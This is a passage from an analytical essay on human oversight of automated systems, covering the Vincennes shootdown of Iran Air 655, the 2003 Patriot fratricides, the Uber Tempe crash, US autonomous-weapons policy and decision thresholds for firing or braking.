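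The experiment also leaves out the condition Vane described. It took a median of 12 minutes and kept participants busy, and it could not measure failures to act when the machine gave no alert. It therefore supports the claim that trained people can catch a machine's errors when they are paying attention, but it provides little evidence about whether they can stay attentive through a long, quiet watch.

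### Patriot and Aegis in different hands

If supervising automation were simply impossible, it would not matter much how an organisation did it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested this idea by comparing the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems can do nearly the same things. Both can leave identification to the crew or do it automatically, both can recommend targets for a person to engage, and both have a setting in which they fire unless someone stops them.

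The study found that the services used these functions very differently, and described the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when the software could do it alone. Aegis crews could also switch on separate functions for sending IFF challenges, assigning identities and removing false tracks, which gave them finer control than the all-or-nothing mode Hawley criticised.

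The study acknowledges that neither approach prevented a disaster. A Navy training manual from 1991 shows how distrust of equipment can be dangerous. It warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The manual came out after the loss of Iran Air 655, so it is evidence of the Navy's general habits, not of what the crew of the Vincennes had learned.

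The comparison's account of the Vincennes is a more serious weakness. It states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The 2026 West Point study goes further, presenting the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification. But Aegis had recorded only a civil code and a steady climb, which do not amount to an identification, and it also displayed the crew's own "F-14" tag. Most of the officers who made the decision never looked at the altitude data, so they can hardly have rejected it out of distrust.

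The comparison includes too few disasters on each side to show which service's approach was safer, but it does show that the services chose how much work to leave to people. The same study's section on airliners supports that more firmly, because airlines have far more experience to draw on. Airbus designs its automation to protect the aircraft from pilots' mistakes, while Boeing has traditionally given pilots more control, and both have good safety records. The study traces the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019 to new software that Boeing had not explained properly to pilots. Trained people can evidently supervise automation well for long periods, but they need to know what it will do.

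### The moral crumple zone

Blaming a person for failing at a job they could not realistically have done is unfair and hides the cause of the failure. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples was Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, facing many alarms, stalled the aircraft.

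The concept describes a person who had little control over an event but took most of the blame for it. Both parts fit the Patriot tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for failing to stop a launch he had not expected.

The Uber operator is a harder case. She was the only person in the car and the person prosecutors charged. She had no say in how the software labelled pedestrians or when it braked, but she controlled where she looked. Elish's idea explains why an account of the crash should not stop at her conduct, as the NTSB recognised, but it does not fully excuse that conduct.

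On the Vincennes and in the Tornado case, the people nearest the weapon largely escaped official blame, and Crowe placed the main responsibility for the loss of Iran Air 655 on Iran. Organisations can therefore protect themselves without blaming an operator, by finding that everyone followed the rules. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita observe that the software is often blamed when automated cars crash, the reverse of what Elish described.

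### What US policy requires of human judgment

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 version, people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

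The Pentagon has since described the policy in stronger terms, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which permits weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon may mean only that someone is always legally responsible, which would not show that this person has the time or information to prevent a mistake.

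Hawley's experience suggests that such a requirement can achieve little. For about 20 years, he writes, air defences had to remain under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials could say that a system met the requirement if it had "a warm body at the system's control station". The present directive is more demanding because it also calls for realistic testing. But a weapon could pass tests with alert operators and still depend in use on people who have been watching a quiet screen for hours.

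On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a 90-day revision that, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, aimed in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Hawley made a similar point about Patriot, which was formally tested so late in its development that there was little chance left to redesign what operators saw and did.

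The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved in the opposite direction from the White House. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make human judgment a legal requirement. The bill would oblige the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment, whereas the directive requires only that designs allow it. The White House's deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive.

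## The view that commanders and companies created the conditions

The Navy had sent the Vincennes to the Gulf, and its captain had taken it into a gun battle, before anyone aboard misread a display. The fourth explanation attributes the disasters mainly to decisions like these, which captains, planners, managers and regulators made hours or years before the final mistake. Its supporters accept that operators erred and that labels were wrong, but argue that better decisions higher up would have prevented those errors or made them harmless.

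### The pursuit of the gunboats

David Evans, a military journalist, made the case against Captain Rogers in a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. He relied mainly on David Carlson, who had commanded the frigate USS Sides that morning and judged the airliner to be no threat. Carlson thought the shootdown resulted from an aggressiveness that Rogers had first shown a month earlier.

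On 2 June an Iranian frigate had stopped a cargo ship to search it for war material bound for Iraq, as international law allowed. Rogers took command of the Sides and ordered it to fall in about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian warship. Captain Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to replace on the Sides, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain released the Sides and told the Vincennes to back off. In his memoir Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and presented himself as the cautious one, but he later accepted that the date was wrong. Hattan confirmed Carlson's version to Evans.

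The table gives the main events of 3 July in Iranian time. The entries for 10:10 and 10:12 come from Evans, and the rest from the Department of Defense report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | The frigate Elmer Montgomery sees seven Iranian gunboats, and soon 13, near merchant ships |
| 7:42 | The task force's surface commander sends the Vincennes north to investigate |
| 9:45 | The Vincennes's helicopter reports fire from a gunboat |
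| 9:48 | The Vincennes sees two groups of boats seven to eight miles away, which then come within about four miles |
| 10:09 | Rogers asks for permission to fire and reports that the boats are closing |
| 10:10 | The Vincennes crosses into Iranian waters |
| 10:11 | Rogers receives permission |
| 10:12 | The gunboats turn towards the American ships |
| 10:13 | The Vincennes opens fire |
| 10:17 | Flight 655 takes off |

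According to Rear Admiral Fogarty's summary, two boats turned towards the American ships and Rogers then asked for permission to fire. Admiral Crowe told a House committee in 1992 that the boats had turned at 10:12. If he remembered correctly, Rogers already had permission to fire when they turned. Evans concluded that the cruiser had been chasing boats that were heading home. A Navy camera crew on the bridge had filmed the ship racing past two gunboats, one with its crew relaxing on deck.

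The evidence is less one-sided than Evans suggests. The boats had come closer earlier, and lookouts on the Montgomery reported small-arms fire. Rear Admiral Less asked Rogers to check that the boats weren't leaving, and Rogers answered that they were closing. He could have been sincere even if the boats had not yet turned, because a ship moving at 30 knots closes on slower boats ahead of it. But in the video, the gunboats fired only after the cruiser did, and their shots fell hundreds of yards short.

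The attack on the helicopter also looks less serious than it first did. Cox describes a burst of about ten rounds ahead of the aircraft, probably a warning. The pilot had orders to stay four miles from the boats but told investigators he had flown within two or three, which he later denied. Rogers told Evans he headed north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans objected that the helicopter was already within the missiles' range and could fly away at three times the ship's speed.

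Rogers insisted in 1992 that he had never entered Iranian waters, but the evidence against him is strong. Crowe, who had first said the ship was in international waters, told the committee that the Aegis tapes showed the crossing. The international inquiry had also placed the ship inside Iranian waters, using data from American naval officers. Crowe argued that the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters peacefully, covered the Vincennes, but that is hard to accept for a ship pursuing gunboats. According to Cox, Rogers had broken standing orders by entering, and Less gave permission to fire without knowing where the ship was.

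The pursuit endangered the airliner because it used up the crew's time and attention. Crowe listed six problems that Rogers "could not control or discount", including the gun battle and the shortage of time. Evans's account suggests that Rogers had partly created both. The airliner was covering about six miles a minute, so each additional ten miles between the ship and the airfield would have given the crew roughly another hundred seconds. Without a gun battle, Rogers could also have looked at the aircraft himself.

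But the pursuit doesn't explain the stray military code or the "F-14" tag, which might have appeared without it. Carlson was not a neutral witness, since he had failed to share his own doubts about the aircraft. He is more believable because he admitted this to Evans and accepted some of the responsibility.

Carlson suspected that investigators had avoided the question of the pursuit because blaming Rogers would have meant blaming Less as well. That is conjecture, but the official account did leave out awkward facts. Censors removed the crossing into Iranian waters from the published report. Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that the Vincennes had gone to help a merchant ship under attack. According to Fogarty's report, finished two weeks later, no merchant ship asked for help that morning.

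### The decision to send an Aegis cruiser

The Navy had developed Aegis mainly for the open ocean, where a crew could expect to see attackers a long way off. Cox writes that the Vincennes was the first ship of its kind to operate in the confined waters of the Gulf, and that the Secretary of Defense approved its deployment over the objection of the Navy's top admiral.

Crowe defended the decision in his endorsement of Fogarty's report. Iran could launch Silkworms, which are large anti-ship missiles, from land at a few minutes' notice, and they would reach their targets in seconds. It had already fired some at Kuwait, damaging two tankers. Aegis was the best American defence against Silkworms, which Crowe considered the gravest threat, so he thought it made sense to send a ship equipped with it. He admitted that being near an airfield on land could "severely" erode the system's advantages.

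The attack on the USS Stark, which killed 37 American sailors in 1987, had shown what could happen to a ship that did not defend itself, which explains why commanders told captains to act early. But neither that attack nor the threat from Silkworm missiles explains why a cruiser had to chase small boats. Evans made this point when he wrote that Rogers should have positioned the ship to deal with missiles and manage the air picture. Crowe's argument therefore defends the deployment well but does little to justify how Rogers used the ship.

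The task force had also been slow to prepare its ships for civilian air traffic. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways airliner landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. The task force first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. Its briefing for newly arrived ships covered civilian traffic only in general terms, without specific routes. Better preparation might have helped, though the crew of the Vincennes did have a timetable that listed Flight 655 and misinterpreted it.

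Crowe assigned "principal responsibility" to Iran, going further than Fogarty, who thought Iran shared the blame. Crowe argued that Iranian boats had started the fighting and that Iran had then let an airliner fly from a joint military and civilian airfield into a gun battle. The United States had also warned airlines in September 1987 that aircraft in the Gulf should be ready to identify themselves.

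His case is weakest on the take-off. The Vincennes opened fire only four minutes before Flight 655 left the ground, so the gunboats or their headquarters would have had to alert the civilian controllers almost at once. Crowe himself thought the pilot probably did not know about the fighting. Iran can more fairly be blamed for continuing to send airliners across a war zone from an airfield that its fighters also used. But the American commanders knew of that risk too, and Iran's decision to keep flying doesn't make it responsible for the identification.

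### Patriot batteries among friendly aircraft

The argument that the organisation created the conditions is simpler for the Patriot shootdowns, because nobody has accused a Patriot commander of looking for a fight. The Army placed a system designed to defend against heavy missile attacks under the return routes of thousands of friendly aircraft, and planners had drawn up those routes without taking the batteries into account.

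The Tornado's loss fits this view especially well because responsibility for the missing protections was divided among the offices in charge of the route, the battery's radios and IFF codes, the software's criteria and the Tornado's cockpit warnings. Each decision might have looked tolerable to the people who made it, since they could assume another protection would work. The Patriot crew could not see how many protections were missing.

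The tactical director misunderstood the standby rule before the F/A-18 shootdown. This was partly his own error, but it was also a predictable result of changing a procedure during a war without retraining the people who had to use it.

The alternatives also carried risks. Keeping the isolated battery out of action until its radios arrived might have saved the Tornado, but it would have left a gap in the defences while Iraq was firing missiles at Kuwait.

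### Uber's safety management

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees at the time of the crash, but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Staff were supposed to follow Uber's corporate norms, including one quoted by IEEE Spectrum, "We have a bias for action and accountability".

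Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode since September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum. Most were minor rear-end collisions, so they gave little warning that the software might miss a pedestrian.

Uber had much clearer warning about its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used cameras inside the cars to catch 18 of them breaking its phone policy, and retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, to whom Uber had given an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She spent about a third of the crash trip looking down. On her first loop of the route, she looked away for 26 seconds while passing through the area where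 the car later hit Elaine Herzberg.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking easier, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

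A second operator might not have seen Herzberg, because the job involved looking at a laptop. The greater benefit may have been in discouraging distraction, since few people would stream a television show throughout a shift with a colleague beside them. The NTSB similarly called the second operator a reminder of the first one's responsibilities. It also found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet.

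### Arizona's oversight and the NTSB's recommendations

Arizona's governor had allowed companies to test automated cars since 2015 without applying for permission. He also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice. According to IEEE Spectrum, one member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without making testing much safer. An order on 1 March 2018 required companies to send the state a written statement about cars with nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber did not have to send a statement because its cars carried an operator.

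The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. Arizona's role is harder to establish than Uber's. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested its cars, had no guidance of its own before the crash either, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules improved safety. But if a state had asked Uber how it kept its operators attentive, the company would at least have had to produce an answer.

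Federal oversight also had a gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, while states regulate drivers. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) pointed out that this division fits test cars badly because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. NHTSA invited companies to describe their safety measures in voluntary reports. By November 2019 only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California alone.

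The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application from every company, with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Uber was asked to finish building a formal system for managing safety. The NTSB (2019) issued the recommendations in December 2019 and requested replies within 90 days.

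NHTSA (2020) declined in March, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety of such systems and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward. In July, NHTSA (2020) confirmed that it did not evaluate the reports it received. As the NTSB accepted, the lack of agreed measures made it hard to judge whether software could recognise pedestrians. It was a weaker reason for not asking whether a company checked on its operators, because answering that question requires no new research.

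Pennsylvania acted more quickly, publishing guidance in July 2018 under which companies testing above 25 miles per hour needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. The state's permit scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there joined it. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but had not changed its rules for other companies by November 2019. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed testing requirements and state oversight among the main issues to address.

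Uber made the most changes. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had a separate safety department, two operators in each car and a camera system that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. It expected to finish its safety management system by 2024. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that the agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, but by then another company owned the division.

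### Liability for the deaths

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the shootdown. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, as part of a $131.8 million settlement that also covered other disputes. It did not accept legal liability, so the payment is not evidence that the organisational view is correct.

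Relatives also sued in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the government and the companies that built Aegis, because the deaths resulted from combat. Crowe told Congress that he found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". Evans replied that military law can hold a commander accountable for conduct that is not criminal.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, said they saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora. The division had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the sale was at least partly a business decision.

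### Why the same organisations usually avoided disaster

This view explains why so many protections were missing at once, which the other three mostly take for granted. The Uber operator's mistake does not explain why she was alone in the car, and a wrong label does not explain why a Patriot crew had no radio link that might have corrected it. The view also directs attention to people who have time to think, such as a manager who can spend weeks deciding whether to keep a second operator, rather than an operator who may have two seconds to brake.

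The main weakness of this view is that the same organisations had run the same systems many times without disaster. American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft in the month before Flight 655 without shooting any of them down. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Anyone who blames the crash on poor management has to explain why it did not happen on one of the earlier trips.

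Part of the answer is that a long run without deaths can be weak evidence of safety. The route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each road death. Suppose Uber's cars were 20 times as deadly as that average. The chance of driving the whole distance without killing anyone would still be

e^(−20 × 560,000 / 90,000,000) ≈ 0.88.

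Uber could therefore have run a very dangerous programme and still had almost a nine in ten chance of a clean record. The figure is rough because city streets differ from the national average, but it shows why the earlier trips are weak evidence that the programme was safe.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". But investigators examined Uber so closely because somebody had died. Several dozen companies were testing automated vehicles, and some of them may also have lacked a safety manager or rarely checked their camera footage. It is hard to say how much those failings raised the risk without knowing how common they were among companies that had no fatal crash.

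Hattan, Carlson and Rogers served in the same task force under the same rules, and Hattan and Carlson wanted to calm situations that Rogers escalated. This is some evidence that the fault lay more in Rogers's own judgment than in the Navy as a whole, although his superiors had seen his conduct on 2 June and left him free to repeat it. The evidence against Uber points more clearly to the organisation. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones even though it checked only occasionally, so its managers had good reason to expect that others were doing the same.

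## How certain a system should be before it acts

A better classifier saves a harmless aircraft only if its output changes what the crew or the software does. A captain who fires whenever he thinks an attack is more likely than not will still fire if new equipment lowers his estimate from 99 to 90 per cent. The value of better identification therefore depends on how certain a system must be before it acts, and on how likely a threat was before any evidence arrived.

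### The threshold for firing

Let p be the probability that an object is a threat, C_f the cost of a false engagement and C_m the cost of a missed threat. Firing does harm if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Holding fire does harm if the object is a threat, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which gives the rule:

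Fire when p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire would do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. The shootdown of Iran Air 655 killed about 290 people, and the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark a year earlier killed 37. Counting only deaths, a captain who expected those tolls from the two errors should be 290/327, or about 89 per cent, sure before firing. If he thought an attack would sink his ship and kill 350 people (an illustrative figure), about 45 per cent would be enough.

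The rule treats the decision as now or never, but a crew that can still fire a minute later risks little by waiting. C_m is therefore small while an aircraft is far away and grows as it approaches, which lowers the threshold for firing. Captain Rogers's conduct fits this pattern, since he held fire at 20 miles and fired at about ten.

How long Rogers could wait depended on the weapon he feared. An Iranian aircraft with Maverick missiles could have hit his ship from ten miles away, but according to Fogarty, an F-14 carrying ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles. At six miles a minute, the difference is about 80 seconds. Rogers also had to fire before the aircraft came too close for his own missiles. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns, its last defence against an incoming missile, was out of order.

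### Two starting points for Flight 655

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the object is a threat, divided by the chance of seeing it if the object is harmless. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of a threat by 20, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The rule also requires starting odds, which come from a comparison group of similar objects. Fogarty's figures provide several such groups for an aircraft coming from Bandar Abbas.

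| Comparison group | Military to civil | Starting chance of a military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian military aircraft and airliners that American ships challenged, 2 June to 2 July | 125 to 2 | 98% |
| F-14s and airliners among those challenges | 7 to 2 | 78% |
| F-14 patrols and scheduled airline flights from Bandar Abbas in a day | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The last row uses the eight F-14 patrols that Fogarty lists for the eight days before the shootdown, an average of one a day, and the ten civil flights on the timetable for 3 July. The estimate is rough because the ten entries share seven flight numbers, so there may have been only seven aircraft, and because the row leaves out Iran's other military planes. Still, moving from the first row to the last changes the odds from about 60 to 1 for a military aircraft to 10 to 1 against an F-14.

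Neither group is quite right. The first group covers only aircraft that crews chose to challenge, so it makes an unidentified aircraft look too dangerous. The last group includes flights to Tehran and Shiraz that would never have approached the ship. Only Flight 655 was bound for Dubai, and it flew twice a week, so over a week F-14s may have outnumbered airliners on that side of the airfield. But this was a Sunday, one of its two days, and the flight was overdue, so an airliner was more likely than usual. The gun battle also raised the chance of a military aircraft, because Iran had sent up F-4s from the same airfield during the fighting on 18 April.

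The next table applies the evidence to the two extremes, treating every military aircraft as an F-14 for simplicity. The likelihood ratios are illustrative. Suppose the Mode II reading, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground, was 20 times more likely if the approaching aircraft was an F-14 than if it was an airliner. Suppose also that an airliner was ten times more likely than an F-14 to climb steadily all the way in, and that an F-14 was ten times more likely than an airliner to dive.

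| Starting odds of an F-14 | After the Mode II reading | With the climb the computers recorded | With the dive the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 2 | 1,250 to 1 (99.9%) | 125 to 1 (99%) | 12,500 to 1 (over 99.9%) |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 1 (67%) | 1 to 5 (17%) | 20 to 1 (95%) |

Someone who bases their starting odds on the challenges ends up almost certain that the aircraft was an F-14, whether it was climbing or diving, while the answer depends on the altitude for someone who starts from the airfield's daily traffic. Both views are reasonable given their starting odds, and the difference may partly explain why Admiral Crowe, who stressed the recent fighting and the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, gave the false report of a descent less weight than General Crist did.

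By the same arithmetic, a new classifier would have to produce evidence about 160 times more likely to come from an airliner than from a fighter to bring the odds of a fighter from 1,250 to 1 to below the 89 per cent threshold. If the initial odds were based on the airfield's traffic, the odds after the Mode II reading would already be below that threshold.

These tables estimate the chance that the aircraft was an F-14, but the firing rule depends on the chance that it was attacking, which is much lower. The last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping that Fogarty records was on 2 February, so apparently none of the 125 military aircraft in the challenge figures attacked a ship. An aircraft approaching during a battle was more dangerous than that record suggests, but nobody had enough examples to estimate how much more.

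Suppose that one in ten F-14s approaching in those circumstances meant to attack, and that shooting down a harmless one would kill its crew of two. With the recorded climb, the expected deaths are:

| Starting odds of an F-14 | If the ship fires | If it holds fire and an attack would kill 37 | If it holds fire and an attack would kill 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| 1 to 10 | 242 | 0.6 | 6 |

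Holding fire is much better at the lower starting odds, even if an attack would sink the ship, but at the higher odds the better choice depends on how bad an attack would be. The people who write a crew's instructions have months to do this calculation, which the crew cannot do in three minutes.

The military code may have been weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. The F-4s that threatened American ships in April had transmitted no code, and a pilot planning a surprise attack has little reason to identify himself as military. The reading therefore made it more likely that the aircraft was an F-14, but perhaps less likely that the F-14 was attacking.

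### Rare errors over 41,000 flights

The volume of air traffic also matters to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. The Defense Science Board argued that 41,000 flights and some 60 Patriot units created millions of chances for error, so even very rare failures could kill friendly crews.

The numbers are roughly right. The Board counted up to 40 American and 22 coalition units, or 62 in total. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also gives more than 41,000 sorties, but lists 41 American and 13 coalition batteries, or 54 in total. Multiplying sorties by units gives 2.2 million observations on the Army's figures and 2.5 million on the Board's.

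But that product assumes that every battery observed every flight, which cannot be right because the batteries were spread over eight countries. A battery could also observe the same aircraft several times, so the true number of observations is unknown. The table shows the expected number of false engagements based on the Board's rounded figure of 60 units, and on an illustrative assumption that five batteries observed each flight.

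| False engagements per observation | 60 batteries observe each flight (2.46 million observations) | Five batteries observe each flight (205,000 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 246 | 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The Board's conclusion still holds after the correction. An error rate of one in a million would be expected to produce about two shootdowns if every battery detected every aircraft, as would a rate of one in 100,000 if five batteries detected each aircraft. Either rate would look excellent in a test with a few hundred aircraft, which would most likely produce no errors. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since they are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 shootdowns per war of this size.

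However, the calculation treats observations as independent, and real errors cluster. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so the aircraft was at risk from every battery whose radar it descended towards, while thousands of aircraft with working transponders were in much less danger. The average risk can therefore be low even when a few aircraft are at high risk.

Exposure also affects how far a crew should believe a missile label. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1 (its figures work out nearer 4,600). If the software labels every real missile correctly and mislabels a fraction f of friendly flights, the share of missile labels that are right is:

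9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

If f is one in 1,000, there are 41 false labels and 18 per cent of labels are right. If f is one in 10,000, 69 per cent are right. Patriots fired at nine real missiles and two aircraft, so 82 per cent of engagements were correct. The share of correct labels was probably lower, because crews also reported false missiles that they did not fire at.

For ballistic missiles, 82 per cent might well be enough. If a missed missile would kill 20 soldiers and a false engagement would kill one or two airmen (again an illustration), the threshold is below 10 per cent. Uncomfortably, this implies that a well-run missile defence might knowingly accept some deaths among friendly pilots.

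The nine successes do not excuse the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew there fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. The Board's summary mentions no Iraqi missile of that type, so the successes are not evidence that the label was reliable. Failing to stop an anti-radiation missile was also less dangerous than failing to stop a ballistic missile. When an American F-16 fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot the next day, it damaged the radar and hurt nobody. Losing a radar could still leave troops exposed to ballistic missiles, but the crew had good reason to demand more certainty before acting on the anti-radiation label than on the ballistic missile label.

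### Uber's one-second wait

Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking was the same trade-off from the other side, with fewer false alarms bought by later braking for real hazards. It makes sense if:

false alarms it clears × harm from each needless hard stop > real hazards × extra harm from braking a second late

A needless stop mainly risks a collision from behind. The NTSB counted 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's test cars, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The agency does not say that false alarms caused any of these collisions, and human drivers also get hit from behind, but they do show that Uber had reason to worry about this risk.

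But the harms are very unequal. If one pedestrian's death counts as much as 1,000 minor rear-end collisions, the wait has to prevent more than 1,000 of those collisions for each death it causes to be justified. No published figures show how many false alarms the wait filtered out. Uber's later tests without it suggest that it may have had little benefit at low speeds, but they are weaker evidence about a car travelling at 45 miles per hour.

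Braking, unlike firing a missile, can also be done by degrees. Software that puts the chance of a hazard at 20 per cent can sound a warning or slow the car a little, and save hard braking for when the hazard is more certain. Volvo's own system worked this way, and in the simulation of the Tempe crash it issued a warning about a second before it braked. Uber's software delayed the warning as well as hard braking, although an unnecessary warning would not have caused a rear-end collision.

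### What waiting cost USS Stark

The best case for acting on weak evidence is the attack on the USS Stark on 17 May 1987. According to the official investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the frigate's crew had known about an Iraqi Mirage fighter for roughly an hour, and the officer in charge of the combat information center assumed that it would fly past. At 9:03 p.m., with the aircraft 43 miles away, a sailor asked to send it a standard radio warning, and the officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed.

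An Iraqi jet launched two Exocet missiles at the USS Stark at 9:07 and 9:08. The ship sent its first warning at about the time of the second launch. Both missiles hit, 37 sailors died, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

Good statistics supported the officer's assumption. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 attack missions of this kind in nine months and hit 40 ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but they had never attacked an American warship. They flew over American ships every day. An analyst who counted only those flights would have put the chance of an attack well below 1 per cent. In the Stark case, the usual traffic made a real threat look harmless, the reverse of what happened with the Vincennes.

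Yet even a small chance of attack can justify firing when holding fire could kill many more people than firing would. The Mirage carried one pilot, so on deaths alone the threshold for firing was 1/38, or under 3 per cent. Starting from one attack in 330 missions, evidence only ten times as likely to come from an attacker as from any other aircraft would have raised the probability above that threshold. The aircraft's turn towards the ship and its radar lock, taken together, were probably stronger evidence than that.

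Taken literally, this would have had American captains shooting down some 30 Iraqi pilots to prevent one such attack. Iraq was practically an ally, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, American commanders particularly wanted to avoid destroying one of its aircraft by mistake. Deaths are therefore too narrow a measure of C_f, and including a diplomatic rupture or a wider war can raise the threshold considerably.

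The Stark case is much stronger evidence for lowering the threshold for warning and preparing than for lowering the threshold for firing. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When the plane was 39 miles away, the crew radioed it to identify itself, turned the ship so its weapons could fire at the plane, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship. Nobody knows whether the preparations deterred him, but they would have done almost no harm if he was not a threat.

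The Stark's crew already had permission to defend themselves. Their rules included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." But two weapons positions were empty as the Mirage closed in, and the Phalanx gun was on standby. The crew had not noticed the attack, so a lower threshold for firing would not have helped them.

An alarm can also be so sensitive that its operator turns it off. The operator of the Stark's electronic warning equipment had silenced the sound that signalled an incoming missile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he said it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The designers had presumably set a low threshold so that the alarm would miss nothing.

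Officers had personal reasons to remember the Stark. The Navy reprimanded the ship's captain and weapons officer, and both were leaving the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 a year later, nobody on board received lasting discipline. Fogarty lists the Stark among the grounds for Rogers's decision to fire. That does not show that Rogers was protecting his career, since the deaths of 37 sailors on the Stark were reason enough. But a service that punishes missed threats and excuses false engagements encourages its captains to fire with less certainty than the deaths alone would justify.

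### The case for demanding more certainty

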